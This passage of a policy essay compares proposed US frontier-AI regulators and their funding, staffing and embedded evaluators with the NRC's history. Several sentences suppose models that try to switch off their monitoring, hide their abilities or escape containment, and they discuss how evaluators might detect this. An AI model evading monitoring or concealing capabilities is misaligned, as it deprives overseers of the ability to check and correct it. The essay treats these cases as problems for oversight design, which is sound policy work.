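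This division is sensible because writing specifications is probably the cheapest part. Testing needs computing power and highly paid engineers, but a specification mainly needs experts with time to argue. CAISI does much broader work on roughly $15 million a year, so Congress could afford specifications even if it won't pay for testing. A shared testing tool funded by developers could be biased by making some dangers easier to measure than others. But anyone who used it could find the bias, whereas a donor's influence on a specification is harder to see.

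They are less clear about where the neutral money would come from. Congress can cut an appropriation, and a foundation that holds shares in a developer isn't neutral. They also want developers to commit to funding and access for several years at a time, in a single agreement so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released. Such an agreement would be a clear improvement on CAISI's current ones, but it would have to be renewed, and a developer can bargain hard when a contract expires. A legal duty to pay and provide access wouldn't have that problem.

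### Speed, expertise and pay

The case for an industry-funded body is that a government agency may be too slow and too poorly funded to do the job. Federal agencies often take years to write a rule, as the Washington Examiner piece points out, while a new generation of AI models appears every few months. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months. A government agency could not keep up that pace if it had to consult the public and justify its costs for each update.

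The NRC's experience partly supports this argument. The agency endorsed NEI's guide to emergency equipment less than six months after ordering plants to prepare, but didn't finish the permanent rule until 2019. Industry drafting was faster, and the engineers who wrote the guide knew the plants, but the NRC kept its right to object.

Pay is a stronger argument for a private body. It could offer salaries well above the federal pay cap, and it could buy the computing power for large tests without waiting for an appropriation. If it offered stable careers, it might also attract people who would otherwise treat a government post as a step toward a job at a developer. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession for this reason. Congress could instead raise pay at a public agency, as it has for the SEC, but it has shown little interest in spending much on AI testing.

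An industry body also makes it easier for developers to take precautions together. A developer that delays a model by a month for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to wait. One of two essays in Lawfare calls this the collective action problem at the heart of AI risk, and argues that supervised self-regulation is a tested way to solve it. But common rules can solve it only if all developers have to follow them, and neither the accord nor the first stage of Hassabis's plan would be binding.

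In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be part of AI regulation but thinks they must never be all of it. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His position is compatible with such an organization doing most of the testing, provided that a public agency can overrule it.

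The agency would need people who understand the tests as well as the NRC's engineers understood NEI's guide. The SEC's staff know brokers well but have no particular expertise in biological weapons or in detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities. If the SEC supervised an AI standards body alone, it would probably approve most technical proposals because it couldn't tell which to reject. CAISSI's engineers would be better reviewers, and a law could require their written opinion on each new test before the SEC approved it.

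Someone must also decide when testing becomes mandatory. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs a safety nonprofit, told Hassabis's supporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" for that change. Hassabis would make testing mandatory once the tests are "effective and robust", but he doesn't name a date or say who would judge. If the body's board decided, developers could help delay their own obligations by arguing that the tests weren't ready. Congress could avoid this by setting a date in law and letting a public agency postpone it only if the agency publishes its reasons.

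## New York's AI office and the agencies proposed in Congress

An industry-funded tester would still need a public agency able to overrule it. New York has created an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), and three proposals in Congress would put a regulator of frontier AI in the US Commerce Department. Anthropic has also circulated a draft law. Most of the debate over these plans is about what an agency could order developers to do. Its budget and staff have received much less attention, although at the NRC they often determined how well the agency could use its powers.

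### New York's office in a department for banks and insurers

The amended RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, creates New York's office. Like California's SB 53, the law relies mainly on developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, it also gives an established financial regulator a part in overseeing developers.

DFS is an unusual place for an AI office, but it has some advantages. Its examiners are used to asking companies for records and following up when the answers are inconsistent. Its main job is also to supervise companies, unlike the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help them grow. But experts on bank capital or flood insurance know little about whether an AI model can do more than its tests show, and the office will have to compete for engineers with developers that pay several times a government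 salary.

DFS recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and the state's lawmakers decide how much it may spend, much as Congress does for the NRC. If DFS charges AI developers the same way, they won't be able to punish the office by withholding payment. But few companies would share the bill. When one of the 95 American reactors closes, the NRC's annual fee for each of the others rises by about 1 percent. If five developers split the cost of an office equally and one left the market, the other four would each owe 25 percent more.

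Splitting the office's cost among developers in proportion to their revenue would be fairer to smaller developers, but the office would then get most of its money from one or two companies. Those companies would have the strongest reason to lobby the legislature for a smaller budget. A charge fixed in advance would weaken that incentive.

The governor picks the head of DFS, subject to a vote in the state senate. *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't bind state agencies, so New York could give the head of its AI office a fixed term and protection from being fired without cause.

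Congress could leave New York's office with little to do by overriding the state's frontier AI law. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, and Anthropic's draft bill would both have overridden such laws in New York, California and Illinois, as Hashim explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). But the three proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

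### Three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced the draft's rules on frontier AI as a separate bill seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

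The other two proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft and is based mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

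| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would regulate | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISSI and the commerce secretary | The Commerce Department |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators, who can certify themselves |
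| What the government requires of a model | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards | No federal definition of a safe model |
| How the government stops a dangerous model | It can block the model | It can refuse approval | The commerce secretary can block release | It must persuade a federal court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Mostly overridden |

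All four plans rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. None would create a board like the NRC's, with staggered terms and seats for both parties.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the power to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organizations that check developers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The summary's definition of the post mentions no Senate vote, fixed term or protection from dismissal.

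A single head can act faster than five commissioners, and a court would probably strike down for-cause protection for a federal official with these powers anyway. But Senate confirmation would be worth adding, because senators could ask a nominee in public which developers they had worked for and which decisions they would stay out of. That would have been a better way to handle Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic than removing him from CAISI within days.

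### Deadlines, budgets and private verifiers

The July bill would have created the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The new official would then have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial.

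Federal hiring is slow, so much of that time could pass before the office had many engineers. It would probably start from whatever the developers had already written. The NRC endorsed the industry's FLEX guide in about the same time, but it had plenty of reactor engineers to check the drafts.

The SAFE AI draft has the opposite problem, because most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this its biggest weakness, given how fast AI is advancing. Some delay would be useful if the agency spent it hiring and training evaluators. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which covers part of the gap. But for more than a year, the secretary, a politician, would have no evaluators inside the company to say whether the model was dangerous.

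Any of these agencies would need much more money than CAISSI has. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is five times the amount in the separate House bill to put CAISSI into law. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and a regulator that had just blocked a popular model might have more trouble getting its next budget passed.

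The proposals' supporters have said more about powers than about budgets. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but gave no budget or number of evaluators. In a letter to the Senate released by ARI (2026), 20 advocacy groups asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but didn't say how to pay or recruit the people who would do the work. Although press releases and open letters aren't expected to include salary scales, a senator could support everything in that letter and still vote for a regulator with too few engineers to enforce the standards.

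The FRONTIER Act would rely partly on private money. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the July version required the very largest developers to retain licensed verification organizations to assess their safety practices continually. This saves the government the cost of testing, but a developer that chooses its own verifier can look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Licensing makes this safer than the White House accord, under which a developer can hire any auditor, because a verifier that approved everything could lose its license. But the government would need staff with the time and knowledge to notice. Letting the regulator assign verifiers to developers would remove most of the incentive for leniency.

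The MONITOR Act would depend even more on capable government staff. Verifiers would supply much of the evidence, but the government would have to approve a model before it could be sold. With too few engineers, the regulator would either delay safe models or approve whatever the verifiers recommended. The NRC's critics complain of the first problem, and Davis-Besse is a warning about the second.

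### What government evaluators would do inside a company

The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff could use them. Schiff had praised a similar idea in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling "truly independent monitors" within the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. His own bill relies on outside verification organizations instead of government testers.

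Covering internal use is a big change. Suppose a developer trains a model that is much better at programming than its last one and wants its researchers to use it to build the next. CAISSI can now test the model only if the company agrees. Under the draft, evaluators would examine it before the researchers could start using it.

Evaluators would also help enforce the draft's most ambitious provision. CAISSI could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, the agency could in effect ban AI research done entirely by AI. Outsiders can't see how quickly an unreleased model is improving, so without evaluators inside the company, CAISSI would mostly have to rely on what the company told it.

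Nuclear plants and banks already have this kind of supervision. The NRC's resident inspectors work at the plants. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors read them, meet managers regularly and investigate a few subjects in depth. They mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks wrong.

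An AI evaluator could work in much the same way. She might begin by reading how the developer decides whether a model is safe to use, then notice that a hacking test gave a surprisingly low score. She could ask for the full record of the test and run it again with the model's safeguards off. If the score doubled, she would ask why the company had reported the lower one.

The strongest reason for supervising AI continuously is that a model can cause harm before its release, while a company is still training it or using it internally. A company can also prepare more easily for a scheduled test than for an unexpected question from someone who knows the company. Each developer has its own tools, habits and ways of measuring risk, which are hard for an outsider to learn in the month before a release.

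Cost is less of an obstacle than it would be in most industries, because so few companies build frontier models. Placing a team of 20 at each of the five developers that have announced testing agreements with CAISSI would take 100 people. At about $400,000 each, which is roughly the NRC's budget divided by its staff, they would cost $40 million a year, excluding computing power. That is more than CAISSI can afford now, but only about 4 percent of what the NRC spends.

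The comparison with nuclear power has a serious weakness because AI has no accepted measure of danger. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff could compare their estimate of the risk with a published limit, though they still let the reactor keep running. An AI evaluator who thinks a model is too risky has no such limit to cite. Supporters of continuous supervision argue that this makes flexible human judgment more necessary, since nobody can yet write a complete set of rules. They are probably right, but the lack of a limit also makes it easier to talk the evaluator out of her concerns.

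The evaluators may not need to work at the company's offices. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can hear a pump that sounds wrong, but the evidence about an AI model is mostly in files that can be read elsewhere. Some American bank examiners work in the banks' offices, while British regulators generally don't. The best reason to put AI evaluators on site is security, because they could examine a model on the company's own computers without making a copy that a spy might steal. For everything else, full access to records and staff matters more than an office. Working at the plant didn't help the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse recognize that the reactor's lid was corroding.

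### When evaluators start to think like the company

People who work with a company every day may come to share its view of what is worth worrying about. For example, an evaluator might spend two years with a developer's safety team, like them, and find them careful. If a test then suggests that a new model has tried to switch off its monitoring, the team might tell her the test is faulty. Because they have said so three times before and been right each time, she might accept the explanation without checking. Nobody has offered her money or a job, and she may not notice that her standards have changed.

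Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Supervisors usually promise to keep what they learn confidential, because companies share more when they don't fear a leak. Evaluators inside AI companies would see trade secrets and security flaws, so most of their work would have to stay private, including any lenient judgments.

The Australian nursing-home study is somewhat reassuring, since inspectors' sympathy for the industry explained little of the difference in how strictly they enforced the rules. But AI evaluators would spend far more time with one company than the inspectors did, and could more easily get a much better-paid job there.

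Moving evaluators between companies is the usual remedy. Some bank supervisors change institutions at least every five years, and the NRC has limited resident inspectors to seven years at a plant. An AI company can change more in one year than a reactor does in seven, so two or three years might be a better limit for AI evaluators. Staggering the moves would keep someone on each team who knows the company's systems.

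Rotating evaluators between companies creates an extra problem in AI. Someone who moves from evaluating OpenAI to evaluating Anthropic would know OpenAI's methods in detail, and both companies would worry about what she might reveal. She could spend a year at the agency's headquarters between the two assignments, so that much of her knowledge would be out of date. She would also need to be under a strict legal duty of confidentiality.

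I think a second review would be more useful than rotation because it can catch a mistake before the evaluator is due to move.

Engineers at headquarters who had never met the company's staff could judge a sample of decisions again from the original test records. In the example above, they would run the monitoring test themselves instead of asking the safety team. The sample should include all the most important decisions and a random selection of the rest, so that neither the company nor its evaluators could predict which cases would escape review.

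The agency could also ask the same question at every company at once. If four developers' models sometimes tried to avoid monitoring and a fifth developer's apparently never did, the fifth might have the safest model, or its evaluators might have searched least thoroughly. Bank supervisors have made more comparisons like this since the 2008 financial crisis showed that examining banks one at a time could miss dangers they shared. Another safeguard is to assign someone to argue against each release, which makes it easier to object without seeming hostile.

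None of this deals with an evaluator who is too strict. An evaluator who can demand any document can overwhelm a company with requests, and engineers may be reluctant to complain about a person who can delay their work. Nuclear plant employees complained of retribution from the NRC in the 1990s. The second reviewers could also hear companies' complaints and overrule demands with no clear connection to safety.

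The evaluators would also need protection from their own government. Under the SAFE AI draft, the commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release and could ignore their warnings for political reasons. Congress could require evaluators to send the relevant committees a written copy of each recommendation, with secret details removed. Otherwise the public might learn only that a model had passed, as happened when Anthropic described CAISSI's tests of its safeguards while the center's own reports were on hold.

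### The law Anthropic drafted

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Companies and advocacy groups often give legislators suggested wording. This draft attracted more criticism than most because Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned about safety, and the draft was weaker in several ways than the FRONTIER Act.

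The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, and the draft would make it hard to fix because the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators.

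Blocking a model would also be difficult. If Commerce officials thought a new model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus, they would have to petition a federal court and make their own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft contained no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

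At Davis-Besse, the NRC acted as though it had to prove that the reactor was unsafe. Anthropic's draft would put a similar burden on the government by law, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for a federal agency able to block a model's release immediately.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. Export controls forced two of its models offline in June, and the government also declared the company a supply-chain risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That may be true, but the fear is reasonable for a company that has been singled out. A law could meet both concerns by letting the regulator stop a model for 30 days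 on its own authority, then requiring a court's approval to extend the order. The court should weigh both the danger of the model and the harm of losing it.

The draft's treatment of state laws is harder to defend. It would override most state rules on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department couldn't decide what counts as a safe model either, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027, so it is strange for his company to propose a law that only Congress could update.

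Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

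Circulating a draft doesn't amount to regulatory capture, since no policy has changed. The draft's secrecy is a bigger concern than its authorship. Outsiders could follow the FLEX guide's development through public meetings and successive drafts. The public saw Anthropic's text only because somebody leaked it, and the company conceded a fault in it within three days. Congress could make such scrutiny routine by requiring companies to publish any draft legislation they give to its members.

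## How AI developers differ from nuclear utilities

The public learned of Anthropic's draft law through a leak, and usually knows even less about a frontier developer's unreleased models. Nuclear utilities have secrets too, but the NRC can demand their records and has engineers who know how a reactor works. Frontier developers are also fewer and richer than utilities, and they disagree more about how governments should regulate them. Most of these differences make the NRC's lessons more important for AI, but in a few cases an AI regulator should do the opposite of what the NRC does.

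### The developers' technical lead

An AI regulator may not have the technical knowledge it needs, because developers publish little about how they train their best models and use some models internally before anyone else sees them. A new engineer at the NRC, by contrast, can learn reactor physics from a textbook. Reactors also change slowly. A plant's first license lasts 40 years, and an inspector who gets to know the plant this year will still recognize it in five. Many plants share a design, so engineers who find a fault at one can look for it at the others, as they did after finding the cracks at Oconee. Even when the NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, its staff had known since 1994 that a leaking nozzle could cause it.

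Even outsiders with unusually good access can tell the public only part of what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

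Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company left METR's main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Like the NRC's published exceptions to industry guides, the table lets readers see roughly what is missing, though they still can't check the estimate.

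Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne's reply (2026), sent the same day under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

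Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy that utilities rarely have. A rival that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research could copy the method, whereas a utility gains little from reading another plant's corrosion reports. But Byrne is right that this is only a reason not to publish the evidence, and that a committee can read it in confidence. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR's staff, so it evidently trusts some outsiders to keep it confidential. The NRC handles plant security this way, giving its inspectors details that it withholds from the public.

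AI developers' technical lead therefore strengthens the main lesson of Davis-Besse, that a regulator needs a legal right to raw data. Anthropic was very open with METR in September, but METR had only the access that the company chose to give it. That same month, Anthropic chose not to let a leading British institute, presumably AISI, test its newest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

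The lead also makes it riskier to copy the way the NRC endorsed the FLEX guide, which worked because NRC engineers knew enough to find the weak parts of the industry's draft. Outsiders can still catch bad reasoning about AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections, which a reviewer could raise without knowing how to train a frontier model, was that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions.

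The speed of change in AI is harder to deal with. The NRC could endorse a guide in 2012 and expect most of it to apply to the same pumps in 2016. An AI regulator that endorsed a developer's test for hacking ability might find within a year that all new models passed it or all failed it, so the test no longer distinguished between them. Giving each endorsement an expiry date would be safer, because staff would have to review the test again before anyone could keep relying on it.

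### What regulators could do with AI of their own

Regulators can use AI too, which should narrow the gap somewhat. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, shows how a small team might do so. The researchers used one AI model to find the citations in 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy, and a second to classify 2,714 sources that simpler methods couldn't. The second model classified half of these with high confidence, and people classified the rest. The researchers checked 623 of the high-confidence classifications by hand and found that 620 were correct.

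An AI regulator could search a developer's test records in much the same way. Suppose a company hands over 100,000 records of its model at work, and the regulator wants to know whether the model ever tried to switch off its monitoring. A few engineers couldn't read them all. An AI model could pick out the suspicious ones, and the engineers could read those and a random sample of the rest to check for any it had missed.

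Using AI models to search developers' records makes staff numbers less of a constraint for AI regulators than for the NRC, which spent more than 250,000 hours reviewing NuScale's application. Regulators still need access to those records, because a model can't search what the developer has withheld.

A regulator would also need a source of AI models for its own work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis, so it was partly using Anthropic's AI to study Anthropic. That was probably harmless, since METR could check the calculations. A regulator would have more reason to worry if it used a developer's model to look for deception by that developer's models. It could buy access to several companies' models and compare their answers, but CAISI has only about $15 million a year for all its work. Even with those models, the regulator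 would be at a disadvantage if the developer's best unreleased model were much more capable than any it could buy.

### A few developers and 95 reactors

Many companies own America's 95 reactors. State regulators set prices for many of these companies and usually let them recover reasonable safety costs from their customers. The others sell power at market prices. Either way, a utility that shuts down a reactor for repairs can buy replacement power and keep its customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, so whenever it has a new model ready, it faces the kind of pressure that FirstEnergy faced over Davis-Besse.

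Utilities also have good reasons to help each other with safety. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and after Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share what they learned. AI developers have some of the same reasons, but sharing a discovery that makes a model safer may also reveal how its developer trained it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that companies could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly. He thinks a government agency or private body would have to pass it between them. An AI regulator could therefore help by passing safety information between companies, which the NRC can mostly leave to the industry.

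Ball argues that the government can keep track of frontier AI without expanding hugely because only a small number of firms build it. He would regulate the companies instead of individual models, since developers now update their models almost every week. Some legal definitions of a frontier model, written before developers began training models to reason at length, would not have covered the first models trained that way.

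The NRC licenses each reactor separately, which makes sense for a machine that stays in one place for decades. An AI regulator should probably license whole companies instead, because if it approved one model and ignored the company's other work, it could miss a more dangerous version already in use inside the company. But a company-wide license is much harder to take away. The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse without affecting the rest of the industry, whereas suspending a leading AI developer would cut off all its customers at once. Officials would be reluctant to do that, and the developer would know it. The regulator would therefore also need smaller penalties, such as an order to stop using one model for AI research.

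The small number of AI developers is a bigger problem for Ball's own proposal. He would let private bodies, authorized by the government, compete to certify developers. Developers that joined would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. But with perhaps six possible customers, a certifier that lost one might go out of business, so it would have more reason to avoid displeasing them than an accountant with hundreds of clients.

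### Dividing a $200 million bill among six developers

Suppose Congress created an AI regulator with a $200 million budget, about a fifth of the NRC's, and made six developers pay for it in proportion to their annual AI revenue. The revenues below are invented, and two of the companies earn much more than the others.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of the bill | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | 50.0% | $100.0 million |
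| B | $40 billion | 28.6% | $57.1 million |
| C | $15 billion | 10.7% | $21.4 million |
| D | $8 billion | 5.7% | $11.4 million |
| E | $5 billion | 3.6% | $7.1 million |
| F | $2 billion | 1.4% | $2.9 million |

Every company pays the same small fraction of its revenue:

$$\frac{200\ \text{million}}{140\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.14\%$$

Constellation Energy, the largest American reactor owner, runs 21 of the country's 95 reactors, although other companies own part of some of them. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* lists the annual fee for each reactor as $5.879 million, including the charge for spent fuel. Constellation's plants therefore owe about $123 million a year. That is 22 percent of what all power reactors pay and just under 20 percent of the NRC's total annual fees, whereas Developer A's share would be half.

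The fee would matter much less to developer A than it does to a reactor's owner. A large reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million a year. Its NRC fee is 1.9 percent of that, or about a week's revenue. Developer A's fee would equal about half a day's revenue.

Utilities already have more to gain from influencing the NRC's decisions than from cutting its budget, and for AI developers the difference would be far greater. If Developer A persuaded Congress to halve the regulator's budget, its fee would fall by half, saving it $50 million. It would take in more than that if an approval came a week earlier and raised its sales that week by 5 percent. A developer might still want a poorly funded regulator, because one with few engineers would ask fewer questions.

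If developer A, which pays half the budget, went bankrupt, the other five would have to pay twice as much to keep the regulator going. By comparison, if Constellation closed all 21 of its reactors, the remaining owners' fees would rise by about 28 percent, assuming the NRC's costs stayed the same and Congress lifted the legal cap. An AI regulator would need a reserve, or a promise from the legislature to cover a sudden shortfall. If the regulator were an industry-run body like FINRA, developer A might also expect a say in how it was run in return for its money.

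The shares could also change quickly. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. No company can grow that fast for long, but if one with revenue of $10 billion grew tenfold while another with $20 billion grew three-and-a-half-fold, the first company's share of their combined bill would rise from 33 to 59 percent in a year. A fee based on old accounts would charge the first company too little and the second too much.

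The definition of revenue would matter even more. Suppose developer D belongs to a technology company with $400 billion in annual revenue, mostly from advertising. If the law counted all of that revenue, D's fee would rise from $11 million to about $150 million, which would give the parent company a strong reason to sue.

### How Meta and TikTok fought the EU's fee

The European Union has already had a dispute of this kind. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. It bases each fee on the platform's average number of monthly users, up to 0.05 percent of the company's worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok sued over their fees for 2023.

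The companies won in September 2025, but on a narrow point. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions it sent to each company. The EU's General Court held that such an important part of the calculation belonged in a separate type of legal act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The court annulled the decisions but kept them in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the method. It found nothing wrong with making the companies pay, and they got no refund. It also upheld the Commission's right to use a common method for counting users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

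Meta expected to owe only €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal (2025). That is a trivial sum for a company of its size, yet it still sued over the formula. The case supports the view that companies can't easily cut off a regulator's funding by refusing to pay a compulsory fee. But it also suggests that a few giant companies will contest details that a smaller company might accept. An AI law should therefore set out the fee formula, instead of leaving an agency to work out later which kind of document it belongs in.

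The European Commission's fee formula would suit AI badly. Meta and TikTok complained that it burdened profitable firms while sparing those that lost money, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). This complaint would have more force in AI, where a developer can lose billions of dollars a year while training one of the world's most capable models. The formula also counts users, and a model that only the company's own researchers use has almost none and earns nothing, though it may need the closest inspection.

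A flat charge would solve part of this problem. If each of the six developers paid $10 million and they divided the other $140 million by revenue, developer A's share would fall from 50 to 40 percent. Developer F would pay $12 million, which is 0.6 percent of its revenue and more than four times its original fee. That is a lot for a small competitor, but it is a smaller share of revenue than a reactor pays, and the regulator may have nearly as much work to do at F as at A. The NRC goes further and charges every reactor the same annual fee. An AI regulator that did the same would charge developer F $33 million.

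### Lobbying, elections and rival developers

Because the fees would be so small, a developer that wanted to influence its regulator would do better to spend money on politics. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of the 2023 total, according to figures that Wei and colleagues collected. That same year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures predate all the bills now before Congress.

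Election spending has grown since then. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, more than CAISI's annual budget, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both sums date from well before November's midterm elections, so the final totals were probably higher.

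This makes the Domenici episode more relevant to AI. A single senator frightened the NRC in 1998 without any comparable spending by the utilities. An AI regulator would face legislators whose recent elections had drawn heavy spending by developers.

AI money goes to both sides of the debate over regulation. The Nuclear Energy Institute usually speaks for the whole nuclear industry, but no group does that for frontier developers. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, while some of its rivals signed. This division can protect a regulator. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus," because governments often defer to it. If one developer says a safety test is impossible and another already runs it, officials can see that the first is wrong.

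Rivalry can also help one company get the rules it wants. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that a large company may ask for a law based on what it already does. The company then has little to change, while its competitors have to pay to catch up. The test it recommends might be very good, which makes this kind of influence hard to condemn or even recognize. Rivals can also bring complaints to politicians, as Amazon did when it took concerns about Anthropic to the treasury secretary, and such complaints may be both true and self-serving.

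An AI regulator could use disagreement among developers by asking several of them for competing drafts of a safety guide. The NRC, by contrast, usually gets one draft from one trade body. Competing drafts would help least where all developers want the same thing. For instance, they might all prefer to keep evaluators away from their unreleased models.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) doubts that new rules are the answer. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favor the large companies best organized to shape them. He prefers general law on fraud, contracts and harm to others, which judges can apply to new cases. The NRC's record gives some support to his warning about rigid rules, since the agency took until 2019 to finish its permanent rule on emergency equipment. But general law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. At Davis-Besse, the reactor's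 lid might have failed within months, but nobody was hurt, so there was no injury to sue over.

### What companies submit and what they withhold

Wei and colleagues' study is still one of the few on how AI companies influence policy. Wei and colleagues held the 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, and kept the experts anonymous so that they could speak freely. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

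After agenda-setting, the experts most often mentioned direct advocacy (13 interviews), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). These counts are only a rough guide. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The interviews also included no one from the industry, who might have disagreed.

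One advocacy group executive compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that both had few credible leaders who had no ties to the industry and wouldn't want a job in it after leaving government. This comparison strengthens the lesson from the NRC that regulators should train their own people. Other experts didn't think the revolving door was a major problem yet. Another interviewee pointed out that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies can help provide. The NRC's system avoids this problem because utilities pay for its engineers but don't choose which posts to fund.

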